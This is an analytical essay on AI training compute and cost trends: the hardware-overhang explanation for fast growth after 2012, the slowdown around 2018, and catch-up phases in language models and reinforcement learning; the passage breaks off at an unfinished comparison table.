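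Cottier and colleagues consider the individual cost estimates in their 2024 study accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and five for those trained on TPUs. They estimate $700,000 for Meta's language model OPT-175B, for example, while Meta's logbook implies about $2 million. The growth rate is more reliable, because underestimating every model's cost by the same factor wouldn't change it. Replacing purchase costs with cloud rental prices roughly doubled the estimated costs but raised the growth rate only to 2.5-fold. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose prices are guesses, raised it to about 3-fold. Neither change brings it close to the early rate for the largest runs.

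The evidence that spending growth slowed is weaker for notable models as a whole. Using the prices of the actual GPUs, Epoch AI's 2023 study found that costs grew about 7-fold a year before September 2015 and 2.2-fold a year afterwards. The intervals don't overlap, but only nine systems fall in the earlier period. Using the average GPU price trend, which allowed it to include 23 early systems, the study found rates of 3.5-fold and 2.8-fold, a difference that could easily be chance. It also found that AlphaGo Zero remained the most expensive training run for about four years, until the language model Megatron-Turing NLG passed it in 2021 at an estimated $2.1 million.

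More recent figures show costs rising faster again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, and growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020. These figures imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training each year, and that spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude. That is near the bottom of the 77% to 92% that Carey's range gives for 2012 to 2017. More money was therefore the main source of growth in both periods, but spending rose unusually fast in the early surge.

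### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

To see how laboratories used the money, Epoch AI split the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 into growth in the number of chips, the training time and the speed of each chip. It fitted a separate trend to each and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the set of AI models. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

For comparison, the first column shows the same split for the rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, assuming that AlphaGo Zero used 5,000 chips for 40 days. The chip-speed share is all the remaining growth, so it includes any change in utilisation.

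| Factor | Growth a year, AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | Growth a year, frontier models since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 4.7-fold | 1.69-fold (1.50–1.91) |
| Training time | 1.5-fold | 1.53-fold (1.37–1.71) |
| Speed of each chip | 1.8-fold | 1.41-fold (1.36–1.48) |

Growth in the number of chips slowed far more than growth in training time or chip speed. The first column compares only two runs, so its exact values are rough, but a modest error in the chip count could not explain a fall from 4.7 to 1.69. Since 2018, extra chips have contributed about 40% of the growth, longer training about a third and faster chips the rest. The share from extra chips rises to 48% if the analysis covers only the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had data on it for only 22 models and left it out.

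Chip speed is also an imperfect measure of what better technology contributed. If a laboratory uses the same number of chips, but each is twice as fast and costs twice as much, its cluster doubles in speed entirely because it spent more money.

### Cheap capacity and new money

Better chips were not the main source of growth, since improvements in price-performance explain less than a quarter of the rise even at Carey's fast rate. This is consistent with the third premise, which requires that most of the growth came from something else. It is harder to tell whether the growth used existing capacity, because a laboratory can spend more on either old machines or new ones.

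AlphaGo Zero's training took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation. Doing this in 40 days on AlexNet's hardware, the GTX 580, would have required about 89,000 cards at 33% utilisation. At $500 each, the cards would have cost $45 million, or perhaps $90 million with servers and networking. The hardware DeepMind used five years later cost $25–35 million. Technical obstacles would have ruled out such a run in 2012, but a large company could already have afforded it. Google's research and development spending in 2017 was so large that $35 million was only about 0.2% of it.

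Absorbing cheap capacity and spending more were largely the same process. To use the cheap computation that gaming had produced, AI researchers had to buy or borrow chips, and their spending rose enormously because it started from two graphics cards in one computer. A large increase in spending is what we would expect if the surge used up an overhang, so it isn't evidence against that explanation.

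The two descriptions differ once runs cost more than anyone would have paid in 2012. Google's face-recognition experiment gives a rough idea of that limit, since it used equipment worth about $1 million, according to The Register. That was 1,000 times the price of AlexNet's cards, and DeepMind's hardware cost 25 to 35 times as much as Google's. The comparison isn't exact, because Google used its machines for only three days. If the equipment's price is spread over two years, those three days cost about $4,100, or 550 times AlexNet's cost, and AlphaGo Zero cost 330 to 470 times as much as Google's experiment. On either basis, between half and two thirds of the growth in spending, measured in orders of magnitude, only brought GPU training up to what Google had already committed to one experiment in 2012. The rest required bigger budgets, part of which went into new TPUs.

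## Why growth slowed around 2018

The largest known training run hardly grew for two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite Lyzhov's 2021 finding that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in May 2020, used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the largest run had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in that time.

This comparison makes the slowdown look as sharp as possible, because it starts from the most extreme run of the earlier period. Epoch AI puts GPT-3's training compute at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,500 petaflop/s-days. The table shows how fast compute grew before and after each of four runs from 2016 and 2017.

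| Run | Petaflop/s-days | Doubling time from AlexNet to this run (months) | Doubling time from this run to GPT-3 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22–31 | 4.0–4.2 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Google translation, with the factor of 32 | 79 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 | 3.3 | 34 |

The size of the slowdown depends a lot on a few unusual runs. If AlphaGo Zero is the dividing point, growth almost stopped. If architecture search is, growth fell from seven- or eightfold a year to about fourfold. If Xception, an ordinary image network, is, growth sped up slightly. The Xception result doesn't refute the slowdown, because Xception was the largest run of 2016 only if one rejects both of the bigger entries.

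### Fitting a line with a bend

Fits to many models are less sensitive to the choice of a single run. To test for a slowdown, analysts compare the usual straight line through the logarithms of compute with a line that bends at some date:

before the break: log₁₀(compute) = *a* + *b* × *t*

after the break: log₁₀(compute) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (*t* − break date)

Here *t* is the publication date in years and *b* is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. After the break, the rate is *b* + *c*, so *c* is negative if growth slowed. Analysts try many break dates and keep the one that fits best.

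A bent line has two more adjustable numbers than a straight one, so it always fits at least as well. To make the comparison fair, analysts use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra number. Apart from a constant, it is

BIC = *n* × ln(average squared error) + *k* × ln(*n*)

for *n* models and *k* adjustable numbers, and the fit with the lower score is better.

In *Scaling AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) used this test on Epoch AI's data. He gives a rule of thumb that a BIC difference below 2 is insignificant and one between 5 and 10 is strong evidence. The difference was 32 in favor of the bent line.

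However, Lohn included only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. After AlphaGo Zero set the record, a model needed about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to qualify, so a single outlier determined which later models he included. Epoch AI dates the slowdown in Lohn's analysis to around 2017 and says that, in general, his selection method is more sensitive to outliers than its own.

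Lohn also pointed to the growing gaps between OpenAI's flagship language models: about 250 days between the first and second GPT, 500 between the second and third, and 1,000 before GPT-4. This is weaker evidence, because compute can grow quickly despite long gaps if each model is much larger than the last. Epoch AI found that compute for the GPT series grew about 11-fold a year, faster than for frontier models overall, although that estimate is based on five models and has an interval of 4- to 63-fold.

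### How firmly the data date the break

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to models that were among the ten largest when released, so an outlier takes up one of ten places and doesn't exclude all the smaller models. It tried two kinds of break in the trend, one where only the slope changes and one where the level can also jump. It ran each fit with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Go programs | Kind of break | BIC improvement over a straight line | Date of break | Growth a year afterwards |
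|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Bend | 20.9 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2-fold (3.6–4.9) |
| Left out | Bend and jump | 19.2 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8-fold (3.8–6.0) |
| Included | Bend | 37.9 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3-fold (2.8–4.1) |
| Included | Bend and jump | 44.2 | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4-fold (3.7–5.3) |

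All four fits were clearly better than a straight line, including when Epoch AI resampled the models 1,000 times. Epoch AI prefers the fit in the first row. It describes that row's range of dates as an 80% interval in its text but as a 90% interval in its table. The range for the break runs from 15 months before January 2018 to 19 months after it. For comparison, the training compute of frontier models grew 6.9-fold a year between 2010 and June 2020, with an interval of 5.9 to 8.0, but that period includes more than two years after the estimated break, so the figure doesn't isolate the fast phase.

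Without the Go programs, the BIC scores of the two kinds of break differ by only 1.7, which is insignificant by Lohn's rule, but the choice between them matters a great deal. If a jump is allowed, the possible break dates span almost six years, and the later growth rate of 4.8-fold is close to the 5.3-fold average for 2010 to 2024. The data would then show a one-time shift in level with little lasting change in the growth rate.

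The case looks even weaker in a second test. Epoch AI repeatedly hid a tenth of the models, fitted a line to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. Without the Go programs, bending the line reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and allowing a jump raised it to 0.54. Individual models scatter so widely around any trend that a bend barely improves predictions.

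The estimated date of the slowdown is fragile because a bent line and a straight one are almost the same near the break, so models from those years provide little evidence of where the bend is. The estimate depends mainly on the slopes fitted to models from several years before and after. A single very large training run near the end of the fast phase can make the first line steeper and move the point where the two lines meet.

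Growth in frontier training compute probably slowed in the late 2010s, perhaps from about sevenfold a year to four- or fivefold. The evidence doesn't date the slowdown to 2018 precisely enough to link it to a particular machine, chip or company decision.

### What a run of 10^22 FLOP needed

Epoch AI offers the overhang as one plausible cause of the slowdown. In its account, machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the available compute. Developers found that scaling up deep learning gave good results, and they trained on small but rapidly growing GPU clusters. Runs beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation and says it doesn't have enough information to tell what caused the slowdown.

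As a check on the threshold, the table gives the number of chips from that period needed to perform 10^22 operations in 30 days at 33% utilisation.

| Chip | Year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1,460 |
| P100 | 2016 | 620 |
| V100, in 32-bit arithmetic | 2017 | 745 |
| V100, using its 16-bit units | 2017 | 94 |

In 2016, a run of 10^22 FLOP would have been a major project. Google's architecture search used 800 GPUs for about four weeks and performed only 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Most large runs of the time used at most 100 GPUs, which a laboratory could assemble from machines it already had. To train one network on 600 or more, it needed fast links between all of them and control of the whole group for weeks. So 10^22 FLOP is a reasonable guess at the largest run that borrowed and improvised clusters could handle.

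The threshold later moved, however. Once laboratories could train in 16-bit arithmetic on V100s, fewer than 100 chips were enough. In 2018, Ott and colleagues were already training translation models at lower precision on 128 GPUs. If Epoch AI's account is right, the limit must have risen with each generation of chips, and runs after 2018 grew about as fast as developers could raise it.

AlphaGo Zero also fits this account poorly. It used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 16 times the threshold, so DeepMind had already gathered enough chips in 2017. But self-play needed far less communication between chips than ordinary training, so a shortage of tightly connected clusters could have slowed ordinary training without limiting game-playing projects. Even so, the known game projects didn't outgrow AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for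 the video game StarCraft II, compared with $35 million for AlphaGo Zero.

### Parallel work and engineering

Perhaps laboratories had the chips but gained little by adding more of them to a run. McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size of about 15,000 images for ImageNet. At 32 images per chip, that batch would occupy about 470 chips. If those chips were P100s, they would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in a month, just under Epoch AI's threshold, and about half of that work would be wasted. The closeness to the threshold is partly luck, because a different number of images per chip would change the result. Still, the estimate shows that ordinary image training could have hit a limit on parallel work near that threshold.

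A lack of parallel methods explains why runs were small in 2014 better than it explains a slowdown in 2018. Facebook and other groups greatly increased the usable batch size in 2017 and 2018, so the limit on parallel work was rising just as growth is supposed to have slowed.

Sevilla and colleagues give more weight to engineering difficulties. By the late 2010s, the largest networks no longer fit in one chip's memory, so developers had to divide the layers among many chips and keep them all busy. This often took a dedicated team, and a mistake could be too expensive to fix. GPT-3's developers tried to remove test questions from its training data, but a bug left some in. They noticed only after training and said the cost made retraining infeasible. A laboratory that gets only one attempt at a training run has good reason to scale up cautiously.

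This explanation partly supports the overhang account, since developers use existing machines and software during a catch-up phase and have to build both afterwards. But if growth slowed because developers lacked software for very large networks, plenty of usable chips may still have been available.

Sevilla and colleagues also mention the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when German and Austrian shops sold graphics cards for up to three times their recommended price. The shortage began about two years after the estimated break, so it could not have started the slowdown, though it could have prolonged it. Another possibility they raise is that companies never disclosed some large models. The slowdown would then partly reflect secrecy, and public data isn't enough to rule that out.

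### Attention moving to language

The record for training compute may also have gone unbroken because ambitious laboratories moved from games to language. The first transformer used about 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, so language models could grow very quickly for years without setting a record. They reached the frontier only around 2020.

Growth rates in different fields are consistent with this. Sevilla and colleagues found that from 2009 to 2022, training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems and every 6.0 months for vision systems. For games they found no consistent trend, and their interval for the growth rate includes shrinking compute. A few Go programs could therefore have set a compute record in 2017 without a steady trend in games to push it higher afterward.

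If this is the whole explanation, the fourth premise is wrong, because the developers of language models had not used up their spare capacity in 2018 and were still catching up. However, the shift to language models explains why AlphaGo Zero's record lasted so long better than it explains why growth in Epoch AI's data still slows when the Go programs are left out. Some language systems were also large before 2018, since Google's translation system was one of the largest training runs of 2016.

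### Doubts about whether size would pay

Lohn attributes the slowdown to diminishing returns, which he thinks had made companies more reluctant to spend. OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems show the pattern. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, Lohn calculates that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of the problems, a $100 million model about 74%, and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. He adds that developers had already passed 94% by using GPT-4 more cleverly.

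These results date from 2023, so they can't have influenced decisions in 2018. Developers' expectations at the time matter more. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after GPT-3's release, says that many people had expected the increase in model size to bring diminishing or even negative returns. Its sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, describes scoffing at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. If many researchers still doubted the value of size in 2020, laboratories may have had plenty of spare capacity in 2018 and chosen not to use it.

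Growth did not return to its earlier pace after GPT-3 proved the doubters wrong, which suggests that doubt was not the only cause of the slowdown. The table projects GPT-3's compute forward at the early rate and at the rate Epoch AI found after 2018, and compares the results with Epoch AI's estimates for two later models.

| Model | Predicted at 6.9-fold a year | Predicted at 4.2-fold a year | Estimated compute |
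|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The slower rate matches closely, as expected, because Epoch AI fitted it to data that included both models. But extrapolating the faster rate gives three times GPT-4's training compute and five times Gemini Ultra's. Something other than disbelief was limiting growth by then, although it may not have been what slowed growth in 2018.

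### What GPT-3's price shows

GPT-3's low training cost is the biggest problem for the claim that growth slowed because developers had used up their capacity. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million. Lohn estimates about $3 million from the public rental price of 1,024 A100 GPUs for a month, which is probably too low for 2020 because the A100 was a newer chip than the V100. Other estimates go up to $12 million, still well below the $35 million that AlphaGo Zero would have cost at public rental prices three years earlier.

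Large technology companies could easily have paid more. Around 2020, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. A $1 billion training run would have taken less than 1% of the three companies' combined annual spending on these items, and the same money would have paid for 200 GPT-3s at $5 million each. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the scale of such models trivial by global standards. OpenAI reportedly received $500 million worth of cloud computing from Microsoft, enough for about 100 runs at $4.6 million each.

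A 2020 analysis concluded from figures like these that a 100- to 1,000-fold overhang remained, and predicted that GPT-3 would prompt projects 100 times larger within months. Nine months later nobody had announced one, and the author conceded that persuading funders was much harder than expected. GPT-4, which used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, came almost three years after it.

The failed forecast doesn't show that companies lacked the money, but it does suggest that they can go years spending far less on training runs than they can afford. That is a problem for any theory in which developers always grow until they hit a limit. A spending ceiling is also hard to use as an explanation, because if the only evidence of willingness to pay is the size of the actual runs, developers will always appear to have reached that ceiling. DeepMind's use of hardware worth $25–35 million in 2017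 is some separate evidence that a run at GPT-3's price was within what at least one company had already accepted.

Renting the machines for a training run costs much less than buying them. Training GPT-3 in a month at 33% utilisation would take about 2,800 V100s, which cost $32 million at list price, excluding servers and networking. A run 100 times larger would need 280,000 V100s to finish in a month, ten times as many as in Summit, one of the largest supercomputers of the time. Those chips would cost $3.2 billion. Several companies attempting this at once could exhaust Nvidia's supply, which was one of the obstacles noted in the 2020 analysis.

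So most of the affordable overhang in 2020 was money. A company could have ordered the machines, but they were not already installed and idle. A hardware overhang in the sense of the fourth premise could have been nearly used up even though budgets were far from exhausted.

### The ceilings in 2018

The technical ceiling is the one developers could most plausibly have reached. With P100s, they could train a single network with perhaps 10^22 FLOP before they needed a purpose-built cluster, new software for dividing the network, or both. Growth would then have slowed because each further increase took engineering work and new equipment. This version of the overhang explanation fits the evidence best, but no direct measurement confirms that laboratories were training at this limit in 2018.

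Whether training runs had reached the limit of available hardware depends on whether AlphaGo Zero is counted. A month on the Summit supercomputer would have provided between 2.3 and 19 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, which left little room for a larger run. For an ordinary run of 10^22 FLOP, it would have provided 37 to 300 times as much. GPT-3 closed most of this gap in 2020. A month on Summit could have supplied only about ten times GPT-3's compute, even at 16-bit precision.

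Growth slowed while the largest runs still cost millions of dollars, clearly less than large companies could afford. Spending on the largest runs had grown about 6- to 10-fold a year up to 2017. At that pace, even starting from $3 million, the cost of the largest run would have reached $1 billion within about three years, and budgets would soon have ended the surge.

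## How long a catch-up phase lasts

Training runs that grow faster than the ceiling above them eventually reach it, and three numbers determine when. Suppose the ceiling starts at *R* times the size of the largest run, so that *R* is the overhang ratio. Runs grow by a factor of *g* a year and the ceiling by a factor of *c*. After *t* years, the two are equal if

*gᵗ* = *R* × *cᵗ*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the catch-up phase:

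*t* = ln *R* / (ln *g* − ln *c*)

The formula works only if *g* is larger than *c*. If both grow at the same rate, the overhang never shrinks.

### The years after 2012

A month on the Titan supercomputer would have provided about 10^5 times AlexNet's training compute. The 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI reported for training compute amounts to 11.5-fold growth a year. A natural choice for the ceiling's growth rate is that of price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the future of AI scaling, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.39 and gets 1.42 by comparing the prices of two recent generations of training systems. The largest GPU supercomputers improved at the same rate over the relevant period. In 32-bit arithmetic, Summit was 6.6 times as powerful as Titan, which had opened about five and a half years earlier.

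*t* = 11.5 / (2.44 − 0.34) ≈ 5.5 years

Counting from September 2012, the catch-up phase would have ended in early 2018, close to Epoch AI's best estimate for the slowdown.

However, this match is not evidence for the overhang explanation. The formula is an accounting identity that holds for any two quantities growing at steady rates. Its inputs also come from hindsight. Titan seems a sensible ceiling because we know that researchers went on to train on large numbers of GPUs, and 11.5 is the growth rate that the runs turned out to have. AlphaGo Zero largely determines that rate, and it is also the run whose compute came within a factor of 2.3 of a month on Summit. Given both facts, the formula has to give five or six years.

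The formula is more useful for showing which inputs matter. The last column uses Epoch AI's growth rate for frontier models up to June 2020.

| Overhang ratio in 2012 | What it could represent | Years at 11.5-fold growth | Years at 6.9-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | a month on Coates and colleagues' 64 graphics cards | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | a tenth of a month on Titan | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | a month on Titan | 5.5 | 7.2 |
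| 1,000,000 | a month on ten Titans | 6.6 | 8.7 |

A tenfold error in the overhang ratio changes the length of the catch-up phase by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. The growth rate of training compute matters more. If the ceiling is a month of computing on Titan, growth of 6.9-fold a year moves the end of the phase to late 2019, just outside Epoch AI's range for the slowdown. The ceiling's growth rate matters too. If Summit's 16-bit speed counts, the ceiling doubled every year, and the catch-up phase lasts 6.6 years even at the faster rate of growth in training compute.

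The first row is a rough version of the technical ceiling, and it gives an end date in 2015 or 2016. But the largest training runs grew faster than ever soon after that. A constant *c* of 1.4 is clearly wrong for this ceiling, because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips.

After 2018, training runs should have grown only as fast as the ceiling, 1.4-fold a year, but the compute used to train frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year. If the ceiling had risen that fast from the beginning, the catch-up phase would have lasted 11 years at the fast rate and 23 at the slower one. The 5.5-year result therefore requires a ceiling that rose slowly while runs were catching up and much faster afterwards. This is plausible, because a laboratory has little reason to build a dedicated cluster while it can still borrow machines, but it is an extra assumption. It also makes the end of a catch-up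 phase harder to recognise, because growth drops only from a fast rate to a slower but still fast one.

### Language models after 2017

Language models seem to have had their own catch-up phase. The ceiling for them was the amount of compute used in the largest training runs in the rest of AI. A company that had already trained a game-playing program on thousands of chips could, in principle, train a language model on as many.

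Epoch AI fitted a trend to the training compute of the ten largest language models at any time between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024. A straight line gives growth of about 10-fold a year. A line with one break fits better, and puts the break in June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021), just after GPT-3's release. Growth after the break is 5.0-fold a year (3.1 to 7.3), similar to the trend for frontier models of all kinds. Epoch AI's interpretation is that language models started from a low base, grew quickly as they became popular and slowed once they reached the frontier.

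In one respect, the evidence for this bend is better than for the one around 2018, because including it reduced the average squared error from 0.51 to 0.42 in Epoch AI's test with hidden models. But the size of the slowdown is uncertain, because a line that can also jump fits about equally well and has a later growth rate of 6.7-fold a year (3.5 to 9.3). Epoch AI found no slowdown when it looked at notable language models of every size. Their compute grew 9.5-fold a year (7.4 to 12.2) over the whole seven years. This is compatible with a catch-up phase, because the compute used for smaller models can keep growing quickly after the largest models have used up the overhang.

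To apply the formula, we need the growth rate before the break. If growth averaged 10-fold a year over seven years and was fivefold a year for the last four, it must have been roughly 25-fold a year for the first three. Neural Architecture Search, one of the largest runs of 2016, used 250 to 350 times as much compute as the first transformer. If compute grew 25-fold a year for language models and 4.2-fold a year at the frontier, language models would have closed that gap in 3.1 to 3.3 years, in the second half of 2020. The calculation is partly circular because the 25-fold rate assumes a break in 2020, but the size of the gap comes from separate data.

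The main weakness is the choice of starting point. Epoch AI started in 2017 because earlier data are scarce, but Google's 2016 translation system was also a language model in the broad sense. From that system to GPT-3, the training compute of the largest language run grew only 2.8-fold a year if OpenAI's guessed multiplier is right, which would mean there was no catch-up. Without the multiplier, it grew 7.2-fold a year. The fast growth may therefore reflect how the transformer grew to the size of existing projects more than how language processing as a whole grew.

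### Reinforcement learning after 2024

The most recent case is the reinforcement learning used to make reasoning models. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts problems such as mathematical questions, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, developers were using far less compute for this second stage than for pre-training.

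In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* tried to estimate how long the second stage of training, the reasoning stage, could keep growing quickly. A chart from OpenAI shows that o3, which came out four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage, because the earliest version of o1 on it used 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still solved about 25% of the problems in a mathematics competition. That score would be very unlikely if the chart included all of the model's training.

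OpenAI published no absolute figures, so Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with similar test scores, as a guide. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest complete training runs used more than 10^26. The gap was therefore at least 170-fold. Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold a year, and Epoch AI put overall growth in training compute at about 4-fold a year:

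*t* = ln 170 / (ln 1,000 − ln 4) ≈ 0.9 years

This agrees with Epoch AI's forecast that reasoning training might reach the frontier within a year and then slow to the general rate. The gap would close in 8 months if each tenfold increase took three months, and in 15 months if each took five.

The starting point is uncertain, but growth is so fast that this barely changes the length of the catch-up phase. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1 used about 20% as much compute as pre-training its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives only 3.75% for the related model R1-Zero. Using the lower share raises the overhang ratio to about 900 and lengthens the catch-up phase by less than four months.

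The gap closed at one company sooner than this calculation suggests. In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning had run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The company said the run used more than ten times as much compute as earlier ones, but it gave no operation count, so outsiders can't check the claim. If one increase of somewhat more than tenfold closed the gap at xAI, that gap had been much smaller than 170-fold, and R1 was a poor guide to what the richest laboratories were already doing.

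Growth becomes expensive near that point. If reinforcement learning costs *r* times as much as pre-training, making reinforcement learning ten times larger multiplies the total cost by (1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*).

| Cost of reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Increase in total cost from a tenfold step |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% | 9.2-fold |

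In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning had grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. In November 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, but were probably close. He wrote that they might manage one or two more tenfold increases before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

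### What happened in 2026

Laboratories kept expanding reinforcement learning. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that it had produced major gains in capability and that leading companies were concentrating on it. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), published a month later, the programming software company Cursor described a coding model that had received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pre-trained base. The model's post-training had used more compute than its pre-training, and Cursor said the model was still improving.

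Cursor's plans then changed as the formula would suggest. In May, its *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company and a partner were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. Once reinforcement learning makes up more than half of the cost, another large increase in it requires a larger overall budget. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in total compute spending at about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, so neither could expand any stage of training 1,000-fold a year for long.

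Elsewhere, reinforcement learning still cost much less than pre-training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for its larger model and $0.9 million for its smaller one. The report doesn't give the cost of pre-training, but it can be estimated. The larger model uses 42 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that 3 × 10^24 FLOP cost DeepSeek about $6 million, and at the same rate Xiaomi's pre-training would have cost about $15 million. Reinforcement learning would then have cost about 17% as much as pre-training for the larger model and, by the same method, 10% for the smaller one. If Xiaomi got more computation per dollar than DeepSeek, its pre-training cost less than this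 estimate and the percentages would be higher.

Xiaomi still had good reason to spend more. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score on a programming test rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. Yet Xiaomi's $2.6 million is less than three times Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million for R1, nearly two years earlier. Not all companies that publish their training methods followed the tenfold steps between o1 and o3.

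No public series shows how fast reinforcement learning grew at the leading laboratories in 2026, so we cannot tell whether growth slowed to 4-fold a year, as Epoch AI predicted. The ceiling may also have risen less than expected during the catch-up phase. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, as saying that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". If companies held back pre-training because reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains, the catch-up phase slowed the ceiling's rise and therefore ended sooner.

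An equal split of compute between the two stages isn't a natural stopping point either. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the best split by training small language models on chess. For each compute budget, they compared models that had stopped pre-training at different points and used the rest of the budget for reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. As the budget for a model with 20 million parameters grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. With little pre-training, the model was too weak to gain much from the puzzles, but further pre-training eventually brought diminishing improvements. Results from chess models this small don't establish what share a laboratory should choose. But at 1,000-fold growth a year, going from a 32% share to a 50% share takes only about seven weeks, so the exact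 target has little effect on how long the catch-up phase lasts.

After the catch-up phase, companies' choices depend on how much they gain from each further increase in reinforcement learning. Ord concluded from two OpenAI charts that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute to answer. If he is right, companies may prefer to spend new money on compute for answering questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that his estimate relies on a few points from charts without absolute numbers, and that methods have probably improved since o3. One published method gains more than twice as much as an older one from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, though at a much smaller scale.

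A catch-up phase in compute may also have sped up progress in what models can do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three measures of capability began rising faster around when reasoning models appeared. All three mainly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The timing is consistent with an effect from compute, but we can't use it to separate that effect from the effect of the new method.

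### Overhangs in other technologies

If catch-up phases are common, other industries should have had them. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger surveyed several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good example. He looked for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend, driven by an input that had kept improving during the pause.

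The closest example of a catch-up phase was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record but never quite returned to the pre-war trend, and then progress paused again.

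The graph that looked most like an overhang was of optical cable capacity, which stalled and then shot back up to its earlier trend. Heninger excluded it because the pause came from the technology itself. The next generation of cables required three simultaneous changes, whereas most earlier generations had required only one. He excluded particle accelerators for a similar reason, since their progress slowed whenever a design reached its limits and sped up when physicists invented a better one.

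Heninger asked what would happen if governments paused AI development and later lifted the ban, and he deliberately excluded cases in which a new method ends a technical pause. Obstacles within the field, not a ban, had kept neural networks small, so his negative answer is weak evidence about 2012. For the same reason, the optical cables are a better comparison than the survey's criteria suggest.

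One of Heninger's explanations for the lack of examples does help explain 2012. An overhang can build up only if the input keeps improving while the technology that could use it stands still. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the long pause in records did not slow engine development. Neural networks were just as unimportant to GPU makers before 2012, because gamers paid for the progress. AI is now one of the main markets for GPUs, and Heninger expects that a ban on AI development would slow chip development too. A future overhang would then grow more slowly than the one before 2012.

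### Three cases with different ceilings

The table compares the three cases in AI. The growth rate for language models is the rough estimate derived above.

| | Large runs after 2012 | Language models after 2017 | Reinforcement learning after 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
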